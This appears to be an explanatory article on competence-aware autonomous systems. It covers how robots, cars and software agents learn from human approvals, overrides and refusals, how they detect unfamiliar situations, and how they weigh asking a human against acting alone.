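# Asking a human for competence feedback when an autonomous agent meets an unknown situation

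## What is competence feedback?

Competence feedback is a signal from a human that tells an autonomous system whether it is allowed, or able, to carry out an action by itself in its current situation. The human might approve a proposed action, refuse it, take over the controls, or watch without intervening. The system records the response and updates its model of what it can do alone. Researchers have developed the idea for robots, driverless cars and software assistants.

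Suppose a robot delivering parcels between offices on a university campus arrives at a closed door in a building it has rarely visited. It can open doors that need a push but not doors that need a pull, and its model can't distinguish them. The robot can try the door anyway, ask a human for permission to try, try while a human watches and is ready to step in, or have the human open the door. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated delivery robot with a similar difficulty. It could see whether doors were blue, green or red, but the colours meant different things in different buildings, and the robot could learn which doors it was allowed to open only from human responses.

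The human in this exchange is the operator, whom some researchers call the "human authority" or the "expert". Researchers on competence-aware systems, a family of planning models that learn from such exchanges, call the operator's responses "feedback signals". *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) defines a feedback signal as a discrete token. An operator can give one explicitly, with a spoken "yes" or a foot on the brake, or implicitly, through facial expression or posture.

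The words "may" and "can" in the definition cover different reasons for the same signal. An operator might refuse to let the robot open a door because the door is too heavy for it, or because the people inside do not want a robot in the room. For driverless cars, Basich and colleagues list a technical limit (snow that interferes with the sensors) and a legal one (a ban on autonomous driving in school zones). A competence-aware system has to recognise such limits but does not need the reasons for them. Its designers consider this an advantage, because the system can then use human knowledge outside its own reasoning. The drawback is that a refusal without a reason gives the robot little information about how to handle a slightly different door.

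### Why designers want a fallback

Basich (2020), in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, calls it "generally either impractical or impossible" to determine fully what a robot can do in an open environment before it leaves the laboratory. Even after thorough testing, the robot's initial permissions will therefore make it rely on the operator too much in some places, which wastes human time, and too little in others, which risks failures.

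Designers cannot list every situation that a machine will meet over months or years. They also cannot simply feed every sensor reading into its planner, because each added feature multiplies the number of situations the planner must tell apart. Ten extra yes-or-no features multiply it by 1,024. Early trials may also lead even cautious developers to overestimate a system's competence, which is a dangerous mistake. It is sensible to start by letting a car drive itself only on highways, by day and in clear weather, but somebody will have to revise those limits.

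The operator also notices things the machine does not. A robot's sensors may miss black ice on a pavement or an obstacle in dense fog, but a person nearby may see both.

With competence feedback, an operator's help both resolves the immediate problem and gives the machine data to learn from. Many machines already rely on human help without learning from it. A planetary rover can halt when its wheel meets unexpected resistance and wait for a new plan from the command centre, and a car can prompt its driver to take over when the lane markings disappear. If nothing in the machine changes afterwards, the same resistance or stretch of road will cause the same request again.

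Competence feedback relies on an operator who knows better than the machine. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that the operator understands the system well enough to stop actions it cannot perform, and gives largely consistent answers. They add that this may not hold in practice.

### States, actions and expected cost

Most work on the subject borrows its vocabulary from automated planning. A *state* is a description of the situation using the features in the agent's model, such as "in the corridor, facing a closed door". An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Actions have uncertain results, so the model also gives the probability of each state that might follow.

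Every action has a cost, which may stand for time, energy or human effort. The *expected cost* of a policy is the average total cost the agent incurs on the way to its goal. It equals the cost of the next action plus the expected cost from each possible next state, weighted by that state's probability. A *stochastic shortest path problem* is to find the policy that reaches a goal from a given start at the lowest expected cost.

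Suppose, for example, that the robot's model gives each push an even chance of opening the door. If *V* is the expected number of pushes until the door opens, then *V* = 1 + ½*V*, so *V* = 2. But if this door opens only with a pull, the robot will push forever, because it has planned correctly using a wrong model. Here, an *unknown situation* is one that the agent's model does not cover, or covers too poorly to predict reliably.

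### Four levels of autonomy and their signals

A *level of autonomy* sets how much human involvement an action requires. Competence-aware systems usually have four levels, which correspond to the robot's options at the door.

| Level | What happens at the door | Signals the operator can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | The operator opens it, by hand or by remote control | None |
| 1. Verified autonomy | The robot proposes to open it and waits for an answer | Approval or disapproval |
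| 2. Supervised autonomy | The robot opens it while the operator watches, ready to take over | Override or silence |
| 3. Unsupervised autonomy | The robot opens it, and nobody needs to be there | Silence; in the 2022 model, also an override by anyone who happens to be present |

After an approval, the robot goes ahead, and in the 2022 model the operator supervises it while it acts. After a disapproval, it stays where it is and has to choose something else. In an override, the operator takes control while the robot is acting. In a car, the system can recognise an override from any braking, accelerating or steering by the human while the car is driving itself.

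Silence is harder to interpret because it amounts to consent when an operator is watching and could intervene, but at the unsupervised level it may only mean that nobody was looking. The 2020 model avoids this problem by allowing signals only at the verified and supervised levels of autonomy. The 2022 version also permits overrides at the unsupervised level, although Basich and colleagues set the probability of an override there to zero in one of their driving simulations.

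Verified autonomy works only where it is safe to stop and wait. In the 2020 simulation of a car passing a parked vehicle, the car could ask for approval before it pulled out. Waiting for an answer was no longer safe once the car was in the oncoming lane, so at the outset the designers let it only drive under supervision or give the human full control there. They removed verified autonomy altogether from their later version of the manoeuvre, because asking for approval before every second-by-second decision would be impractical or even dangerous.

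Full human control guarantees that the task can end. Basich and colleagues prove that the task may be impossible to finish without this level, using a system whose only level requires a "yes" from the operator before every action. If the operator always says "no", the system never leaves its starting state, so no policy will reach the goal.

This literature defines *competence* as the level of autonomy at which an action in a given state has the lowest cost, given full knowledge of how the operator responds. This is usually the highest level the operator allows, but an operator who distrusts a car may allow unsupervised driving and then intervene so often that supervised driving would have had a lower cost.

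Basich and colleagues define competence for the human and the machine together, which is an odd use of the word. They accept that a robot able to open every door on campus has low competence if its operator refuses every request. Their definition avoids an arbitrary pass mark for competence, such as a 95 per cent success rate. But a competence-aware system that has learned its competence perfectly has learned what its operator will accept and at what cost. How closely that matches its physical abilities depends on how well the operator understands them.

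### Deferral, clarification and demonstration

A robot can ask a human for several different things, and the literature does not always distinguish them. At the door, the robot might ask "May I open this?" or "Please open this for me". Both are forms of *deferral*, in which the robot passes the decision to the operator, who either rules on the proposed action or takes over. If the robot asks "Does this door open inwards?", it is requesting *clarification*, a missing fact that it will use to make the decision itself. It might also request a *demonstration* by asking the operator to open the door so that it can copy the movement.

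The robot learns different things from different replies. From "It opens inwards", it learns how this door works but not whether it may go through. An approval gives it permission without explaining why. Research on clarification has therefore focused on how the question is worded. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) reports that robots do better when they ask about the specific difficulty, such as whether the object a person wants is to the left of another one, than when they ask the person to rephrase the whole request.

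Some questions can be read as requests for either permission or help. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, tested a remotely driven robot that asked its human driver "Can I drive through?" and attached an image from its forward camera. The question sounds like a request for permission, but the designers meant it as a request for help with perception, since a human might be able to tell from the picture whether the way was clear. One test driver found that the question did not make clear enough what the robot would be driving through. If he had answered "no", he could have meant that the gap looked too narrow or that he did not want the robot to go there, and the robot would have had to draw different conclusions from each.

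Deferral and demonstration can be the same physical act. When the operator opens the door, a robot that learns from demonstrations uses the episode to improve how it opens doors. A competence-aware system keeps its own method and records only the outcome of the operator's action, so that it can predict what will happen the next time a human takes over.

Some researchers instead have operators score each action with a number, and the robot learns to choose actions that earn high scores. Basich and colleagues prefer a few discrete tokens because operators can give them with little effort and the system is unlikely to misinterpret them. However, the tokens don't indicate severity, so the robot can't distinguish a refusal meant to prevent a scratched door from one meant to prevent an injury. Basich and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

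### From adjustable autonomy to competence-aware systems

The oldest line of research is *adjustable autonomy*, the study of agents that vary their own independence by passing decisions to others. By 2000, researchers had proposed several rules for when an agent should pass on a decision: when the human's decision has the higher expected value, when the agent is uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the agent lacks the ability to decide.

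Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe an early system, from around 2000, that collected something very close to competence feedback. Their research group at the University of Southern California gave each member a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered people for presentations. For each decision, Friday asked its user what to do and whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It learned two decision trees from the answers, one for choosing an action and one for choosing when to hand over to the user.

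Early tests went well, but later a Friday that had learned to hand over a decision would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The group added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own, and put the system into continuous use. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced a choice. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, correctly following a rule it had learned. Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent had to weigh the harm from errors, delays and interruptions explicitly and plan several steps ahead. They rebuilt the system on a Markov decision process, a broader class of planning model that includes stochastic shortest path problems.

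In robotics, *Collaborative Control* (Fong, 2001) proposed that a remotely driven vehicle should hold a dialogue with its driver and adjust its autonomy to the situation and the driver's abilities. The robot could consult the human much as it consulted its other modules. A later study by Fong and colleagues, with eight volunteers in a cluttered laboratory, found that the dialogue helped people understand the robot's problems and that human help was a limited resource. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) applied a similar idea to robots that serve people in buildings and receive help from them in return, such as the CoBot office robots.

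*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) introduced the term "semi-autonomous systems" for machines that need some human intervention to complete a task, and defined their basic properties. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) addressed how to pass control between agent and human quickly, safely and smoothly.

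Basich, Zilberstein and their co-authors introduced competence-aware systems in 2020. They kept the explicit costs of the earlier planning models and extended adjustable autonomy with a model of several kinds of human feedback and a learned prediction of which kind the operator will give. A second paper that year dealt with feedback that seems random because the operator is responding to something missing from the robot's model, and the 2022 article combined the two. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extends the model to several operators who differ from one another. Most of the published results come from simulations with simulated operators, though the group has also run preliminary tests on a prototype driverless car.

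## How does an agent notice an unknown situation?

A robot that keeps pushing on a pull-only door has a wrong model and no way to detect the mistake. To ask for help in time, it needs to compute a number from its sensor readings or predictions and turn to the operator when that number passes a threshold. The number can measure how unfamiliar the scene is, how much several models disagree about it, how likely the robot's perception is to fail, or how many actions remain plausible.

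Triggers differ in the kind of uncertainty they detect. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) uses the standard terms *epistemic* and *aleatoric*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of a model, such as a neural network that has only processed outdoor scenes and now receives an indoor one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, as when a camera points into deep shadow. A better model reduces only epistemic uncertainty. An unknown situation is mainly an epistemic problem, though either kind of uncertainty can make a robot fail.

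### Novelty scores

The most direct way to notice an unknown situation is to measure how far an input lies from the agent's training data. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. It learns to do this well for inputs like its training data. If a robot's autoencoder was trained only on dry office corridors, it will usually reconstruct a flooded stairwell poorly. The difference between the original and the reconstruction, called the *reconstruction error*, is the novelty score.

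A *variational autoencoder* gives each input a probability distribution over codes, and training pulls these distributions towards a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The novelty score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far an input's distribution departs from that curve. For a single-number code with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the variance is 1, an input scores 0.02 when its code has mean 0.2 and 4.5 when the mean is 3.

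However, novelty is not the same as difficulty. A new poster on the corridor wall may raise the score without affecting the robot's driving. Rabiee and Biswas point out that these scores also fail to capture aleatoric uncertainty, so the camera can fail in a familiar but badly lit corridor without setting off an alarm.

Every trigger makes both kinds of error, and moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other. This table uses invented counts for 1,000 situations, including 50 in which the robot would fail if it acted alone.

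| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 2 | 300 |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| High | 25 | 25 | 10 |

*Recall*, the share of failures that the trigger catches, is 96, 80 and 50 per cent from top to bottom. *Precision*, the share of questions that were justified, is 14, 33 and 71 per cent. Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more failures but adds 70 needless questions, about five per failure. Lowering it again catches only eight more and adds 220 needless questions, nearly 28 per failure. Because failures are rare here, even the medium setting produces twice as many needless questions as useful ones.

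### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train an *ensemble*, which is a set of copies of the same network that start from different random points, and compare their outputs. The outputs should be similar where the training data were plentiful and differ where the data were sparse. *Monte Carlo dropout*, a variant that needs less computation, trains one network and runs it several times on each input, switching off randomly chosen units each time.

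Suppose an ensemble of three networks estimates the distance to a wall, and the designers assume each network's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The ensemble's variance is 0.5 squared plus the variance of the three estimates. For estimates of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 metres, the total is about 0.26. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of being wrong by more than a metre is about 5 per cent. For estimates of 2, 4 and 9 metres, the variance is about 8.9 and the chance rises to 74 per cent. ThriftyDAgger, a method by which robots learn from human takeovers, uses such disagreement as one of its triggers for requesting a takeover.

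The assumed error of 0.5 metres matters because, if the designers set it too low, three networks that happen to agree will produce a failure probability close to zero. Rabiee and Biswas tested this with a depth-estimating network in a driving simulator, counting any error above one metre as a failure. They trained three copies in a simulated city and tested them both there and in a residential neighbourhood absent from the training data. Without tuning, the ensemble's recall was 0.57 in the city and 0.50 in the neighbourhood. These figures appear to be averages over failures and non-failures. If so, the untuned ensemble did no better in the unfamiliar neighbourhood than a detector that never raises an alarm, which would also get 0.50.

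After the researchers tuned the assumed error on city data, recall rose to 0.85 in the city and 0.83 in the neighbourhood. That is encouraging, but both environments came from the same simulator, so the neighbourhood was only mildly novel.

Tuning can't help when all the models make the same mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built an ensemble by giving a language model 20 different versions of a prompt and counting how often it chose each possible robot action. In some scenes all 20 runs missed the correct action, so it received a probability of zero. The method also took 20 times as much computation as a single run.

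### Introspective perception

An agent can instead learn to predict its own errors. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) proposed a separate failure predictor that uses raw sensor data, and argued that this works better than relying on a classifier's own uncertainty. Rabiee and Biswas developed the idea into a method that needs no human labels.

The robot has a main perception system, which might estimate distances from a pair of cameras, and a second network that predicts the main system's error from the same images. To get past errors for training the second network, the robot can compare the main system's estimates with those of a better sensor, such as a depth camera that only some robots in a fleet carry. It can also approximate an error by comparing its first estimate of where an object was with a later one, which is usually more accurate because the robot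 has since driven past the object and viewed it from several positions.

One version of the system tracked a robot's position from camera images and gave less weight to the parts of each image that the second network marked as unreliable. On a campus dataset of more than seven kilometres, the mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres. The network had learned to mark reflections, glare, pedestrians and the robot's own shadow as unreliable, although nobody had listed these as hazards.

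The introspective network's advantage over an ensemble is less clear when the only task is to raise an alarm. In the simulated neighbourhood, its recall of 0.82 was about the same as the tuned ensemble's, but its precision was lower. Its predicted probabilities matched the actual errors better, and it needed less memory and computation.

A perception error doesn't always cause a task to fail. A robot can misjudge the distance to a far wall and still deliver its parcel. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds another predictor, which estimates from the suspect parts of an image whether navigation will fail. Its training labels came from moments when a human operator intervened. Designers of the original competence-aware system had to list the features that might be relevant to failure, but this predictor learned them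 from images.

In a simulated town that was new to the robot, the system correctly predicted more than 70 per cent of navigation failures. When Rabiee and colleagues used the predictions to plan routes for a real robot on one floor of a building, it completed all 20 of its tasks. A planner that learned only from the locations of past failures completed 16. The robot used the predicted probability of failure to choose another route, but a designer could also use it to decide when the robot should ask a human a question.

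Most of the wrong predictions involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples. The failure predictor is also a learned model, and it has the same difficulty with unfamiliar inputs as the system it monitors. Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge this but argue that a fleet can keep collecting training data wherever it works. That data helps on later visits to a place but does little for the first visit.

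### Conformal prediction

With the triggers above, designers have to find a sensible threshold themselves. *Conformal prediction* calculates one from the error rate they are willing to accept. It needs a set of practice cases with known answers, called the *calibration set*, and a model that gives each possible answer a confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose a kitchen robot uses a language model to score possible next actions. Its designers collect nine practice scenes and mark the correct action in each. For each scene they compute a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means low confidence. From lowest to highest, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85.

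For *N* practice scenes and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold *q* is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With nine practice scenes and an accepted error rate of 20 per cent, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is at least 1 − *q*, or 0.40. It acts if exactly one action remains and asks a human if more than one does.

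Suppose a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.43. Both survive, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the confidences had been 0.70 and 0.20, only the plastic bowl would have survived and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. With an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, *q* would be the ninth score, 0.85, and any action with a confidence of at least 0.15 would survive, so the robot would ask in both cases. An error rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 practice scenes. Here it would require a tenth score, and there are only nine, so every action would survive and the robot would always ask.

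If the new scene comes from the same source as the nine practice scenes, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ordering. It therefore has at least an 80 per cent chance of being no higher than the eighth practice score, in which case the method keeps the correct action. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate.

### KnowNo

Ren and colleagues applied this rule to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and believed they were the first to use conformal prediction for language-based planning. In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five lettered options, and the system uses the probability of each letter as the confidence in that option, so an action isn't penalised for having a longer description.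 If the rule leaves several options, the operator chooses among them.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole practice sequence by the lowest confidence that the correct action had at any step. A threshold low enough to include the correct action at that step also includes it at every other step, so the guarantee applies to the complete task.

The first test of KnowNo used a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions such as "a few blocks". The target success rate was 85 per cent, and KnowNo came closer to its target overall than the alternatives. Two further tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, including the two bowls. The comparison method added options in order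 of confidence until their combined confidence reached a fixed level, set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Food sorting, comparison | – | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Food sorting, no questions | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
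| Kitchen, comparison | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no questions | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the comparison method and succeeded about as often, but it still asked a lot, with at least one question in 92 per cent of food-sorting trials. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the help rates are weak evidence of how often a household robot would interrupt its owner.

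With a weaker language model, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help more often. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters regardless of the question, the plan was still correct 87 per cent of the time, but the help rate rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) refines the step after the alarm by using the surviving options to decide which of several experts to ask. The method compares the experts' past accuracy on those options alone. If an image of a skin lesion leaves two possible diagnoses, the method would choose an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time on that pair, but 65 per cent overall, over a better generalist. On a standard set of everyday images, it needed 1,500 labelled examples per expert, compared with 50,000 for systems that train a model to choose the expert.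 The tests covered image classification, not robots, and the experts in the skin-lesion test were synthetic.

They also note that, with the nonconformity score used here, accepting more errors can eventually produce more questions. In the kitchen example, an accepted error rate of 50 per cent raises the required confidence to 0.78. Neither bowl reaches it in either scene, so no action remains. Bary and colleagues pass such cases to the most accurate expert, and KnowNo also asks unless exactly one option remains.

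### What the conformal guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will succeed in at least a chosen share of new scenarios if several conditions hold. The new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, each drawn independently. The operator must answer correctly whenever the robot asks. The language model's text input must describe every relevant object, and the arm must be able to carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the plan was correct 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, below the 85 per cent target.

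The calibration set could also be easy by chance. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and tightened the threshold until the guarantee held for 99 per cent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling the examples took up to four hours.

The condition about distribution matters most for unknown situations. The guarantee applies to the average success rate across scenarios, not to each one. If one scenario in 20 is unfamiliar, a robot could choose correctly in 89.5 per cent of the familiar scenarios, fail in every unfamiliar one, and still reach 85 per cent overall. If it then moved to a building where half the scenarios were unfamiliar, its success rate would fall to about 45 per cent. The guarantee would no longer apply, because the score of a scenario from the new building wouldn't be equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores.

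The robot may still ask for help in the new building, because an unfamiliar scene can spread the model's confidence over several actions and leave either more than one option or none. But if the model gives a wrong action a confidence of 0.95, only that action will remain, and the robot will carry it out without asking. Conformal prediction is therefore better at detecting ambiguity in familiar kinds of scenes than at detecting unfamiliar scenes.

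*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for language-model agents and notes that the assumption of independent draws from one distribution generally fails when an agent acts over many steps. It also shows that accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole task. If each of ten steps is correct 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are correct could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, depending on whether the errors occur in different runs or in the same ones. KnowNo avoids this problem within a task by calibrating on whole sequences, but it still needs new tasks to resemble the ones it was calibrated on.

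### Blind spots

An agent can't recognize some situations as unknown because its model has no feature that distinguishes them from safe ones. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car's model represents the scene as ordinary traffic, and the car drives on with full confidence instead of pulling over.

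A *blind spot* is a state in the agent's representation that corresponds to at least one real situation in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. For example, the representation may be the same whether or not an ambulance is present. A novelty score that depends only on that representation will then be the same for both scenes, so changing its threshold won't help. Comparing several models that share the representation won't help either, because they will agree with one another. A score computed from the raw camera image might still reflect the ambulance's presence, which is one reason to run a failure predictor on raw data.

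Ramakrishnan and colleagues used human feedback to find blind spots. In *corrections*, the agent acts while an expert watches and stops it before an unacceptable action. In *demonstrations*, the expert performs the task and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. One correction proves that a state is a blind spot, but passing through a state many times without being corrected doesn't prove that it is safe, because a hazard such as an ambulance may not have appeared yet. A difference from a demonstration is weaker evidence than a correction, since both actions may be acceptable.

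The method first estimates how reliable the labels are and combines the labels for each state into a single judgement. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that the agent has not visited. The classifier works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can detect. For example, the car has no feature for "ambulance", but it may have features for a vehicle's size and colour.

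Careless actions can look like signs of a blind spot too. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a program that infers an agent's blind spots from its behaviour, and tests the program on a simulated agent that could not tell red from green. When the agent's actions contained 30 per cent noise, a version of the program that did not allow for noise reported blind spots that the agent did not have. Similarly, an operator's inconsistent answers may or may not mean that a feature is missing.

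Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their method on two simple video games, with a program in place of the human expert. In one, a bird had to fly between pipes made of copper or steel. Flying high near a copper pipe brought a heavy penalty, but the agent couldn't detect the material. When the simulated expert objected only to serious mistakes, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. After learning from corrections, the agent asked in 14 per cent of states and scored −125, closing more than half the gap between those two scores.

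Demonstrations gave worse results. An agent that treated every difference from the expert as a possible blind spot asked more often, in 23 per cent of states, and scored −186. In another version, the expert reviewed the differences after each demonstration and marked some as harmless. That agent asked in only 5 per cent of states and scored −373, which was worse than never asking. The expert had flown low near copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations did not include the dangerous states that the agent would reach by flying high. The expert had also marked as harmless the early states in which the agent could still have asked for help.

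## When should the agent act, ask or hand over?

After a novelty score or a failure predictor raises an alarm, the agent must still decide what to do next. Asking a question takes up somebody's time, the operator may refuse, and the possible failure may be trivial or serious. A competence-aware system weighs these factors in one planning problem. For each state, it chooses an action and a level of autonomy together, so as to reach its goal at the lowest expected cost.

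### Three models in one plan

Basich and colleagues build the planning problem from three smaller models. The *domain model* is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. Its transition function, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and its cost function, *C*(*s*, *a*), gives the cost of taking that action in that state. For the robot at the closed door, this model includes corridors, doors and the chance that pushing a door will open it, but not people.

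The *autonomy model* consists of the levels of autonomy, an autonomy profile and a cost of autonomy. The *autonomy profile*, κ, specifies which levels the agent may use for each action in each state. Some restrictions are permanent, such as a rule against handing control to a drowsy driver. Others are provisional. For example, a car that can't see the oncoming lane may at first have to ask before edging forward, but later be allowed to do so alone. The *cost of autonomy*, μ, measures the burden a level places on the machine, such as the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator to become free.

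When the driver is drowsy, the car can't use full human control, the level that guarantees that a task can end. It needs some other safe way to finish, such as pulling over.

The *feedback model* describes the operator. It contains the possible signals and a *feedback profile*, λ, which gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. The *human cost*, ρ, covers the operator's time, effort and stress. For example, watching a car turn left may demand less of a driver than making the turn. The *human transition function*, τ, gives the probability that an operator who takes control will leave the system in a given state.

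The agent starts without knowing λ or τ and estimates them from the operator's responses. If it knew both exactly, it could calculate its competence immediately. Designers could then leave the autonomy profile unrestricted, provided the operator reliably overrode every forbidden action. That would save the designers work but make the operator responsible for enforcing every limit.

Basich and colleagues combine the three models by adding to each state the level that the agent used for its previous action. A robot with 1,000 states and four levels therefore plans over 4,000 combined states. The previous level matters because a driver who has already been supervising may be less likely to override than one who has not been watching. Including it also lets designers add a small penalty for each change of level, which discourages the car from passing control back and forth. Basich and colleagues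 acknowledge that the previous level alone can't represent the fatigue that builds up over repeated takeovers.

### How the level changes the outcome

Pushing the same door can end differently at each level of autonomy. Suppose the robot's push opens the door half the time, the operator accepts the push nine times in ten, and an operator who takes over always opens the door. The table applies Basich and colleagues' 2020 transition rule to this invented case.

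| Level | Probability of reaching state *s′* | Chance that the door opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | τ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | 100% |
| 1. Verified | λ(approval) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + λ(disapproval) × [*s′* = *s*] | 45% |
| 2. Supervised | λ(silence) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + λ(override) × τ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | 55% |
| 3. Unsupervised | *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | 50% |

The term [*s′* = *s*] equals 1 if the state has not changed and 0 otherwise.

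The outcome depends only on the human when the robot has no autonomy, and only on the robot when it acts without supervision. With verified autonomy, the human approves 90 of every 100 requests to push the door, and 45 of those pushes open it. The ten refusals leave the robot where it was, and it has to choose again. With supervised autonomy, 45 pushes also open the door, but the operator takes over in ten other cases and opens it each time.

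In the 2022 version of the rule, unsupervised autonomy has the same formula as supervised autonomy, usually with a lower chance of an override.

### The cost of one decision

In their 2022 simulation of a car finding its way around Amherst, Massachusetts, Basich and colleagues assigned a cost of 10 to a manoeuvre under human control. Asking for approval has a cost of 2, plus 3 if the operator refuses. Supervised driving has a cost of 1, plus 10 if the operator overrides, because the human then has to finish the manoeuvre. Unsupervised driving adds no cost.

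Let *p* be the probability that the operator accepts the manoeuvre, either by approving it when asked or by not intervening when supervising. In the simulation, a refused car has to choose a different action, but for simplicity this calculation assumes that a refusal leads to human control. Excluding the cost of the manoeuvre itself, the expected cost is 2 + (3 + 10)(1 − *p*) = 2 + 13(1 − *p*) for asking and 1 + 10(1 − *p*) for supervision.

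| Chance of acceptance, *p* | Asking first | Supervision | Human control | Supervision with an added harm of 20 per override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 10 | 16.0 |
| 0.05 | 14.35 | 10.5 | 10 | 29.5 |

With the published costs, asking has a higher expected cost than supervision at every value of *p*. Supervision has the lowest expected cost of the three options unless *p* is below 0.1, where an override is so likely that the car might as well hand over at once.

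Dropping the simplification does not strengthen the case for asking. Suppose a refused car can take an alternative with a lower cost than human control, such as another turning. If that cost is low enough for a refusal to do little harm, the car does better to take the alternative without asking. If it is high, supervision is again better than asking. With these costs, no value of *p* makes asking the lowest-cost choice.

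Supervision looks attractive because the published costs assume that the operator always steps in before any damage occurs. The last column of the table drops that assumption and adds a harm of 20 to every override, an illustrative figure that does not come from the study. It represents an operator who often brakes only after the car has scraped something. Supervision then costs 1 + 30(1 − *p*), so at *p* = 0.9 it costs 4.0, while asking first costs 3.3.

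With this added harm, asking has the lowest expected loss of the three options when *p* is between about 0.38 and 0.94. Above that range, refusals are too rare to justify asking every time. Below it, the operator will probably refuse, so the car saves effort by handing over immediately. The range narrows as the harm gets smaller, and disappears when the harm is below about 4.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the operator's answer is in doubt and an override would come too late to prevent much of the damage.

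The table omits unsupervised driving because its cost would be zero, the lowest in every row. In the simulation, turns at junctions always succeed and nobody overrides an unsupervised car, so a car that considered only cost would always drive unsupervised. Only the autonomy profile prevents this, by allowing unsupervised driving on clear roads from the start but requiring the operator's permission to add it elsewhere. The operator's judgement that a junction is too dangerous therefore affects the plan mainly through a missing permission, with no cost assigned to the danger itself.

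### Why the agent asks at all

One reason to let the agent ask, even if asking is never the best choice under the published costs, is that the autonomy profile can rule out the lower-cost options. At doors and crossings, the delivery robot in the 2020 simulation could at first only ask or hand over. Basich and colleagues report that it asked for approval before 46 per cent of its actions in its first delivery. By the 25th, it was carrying out half of its actions under supervision. By the 150th, humans controlled 12.5 per cent of its actions, and it carried out the other 87.5 per cent without asking or being supervised.

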